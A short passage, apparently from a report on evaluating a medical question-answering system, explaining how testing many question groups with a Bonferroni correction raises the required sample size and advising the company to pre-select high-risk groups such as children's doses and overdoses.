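Testing many groups makes this worse, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten groups of 40 and a Bonferroni correction, the smallest reliably detectable change rises to about 26 points. To keep it at 20 points, the company would need 1.7 times as many answers in every group. The increase is larger for Pope and colleagues' method. To detect a moderate difference 80% of the time, it needs 144 ratings for a single description, but 412 under the strictest threshold for 135 descriptions.

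The company should therefore choose in advance a few groups where mistakes could do the most harm, such as children's doses, drug interactions and overdoses, and write extra questions for them. It can still look through the other groups for surprises, but should use new questions to confirm anything it finds.
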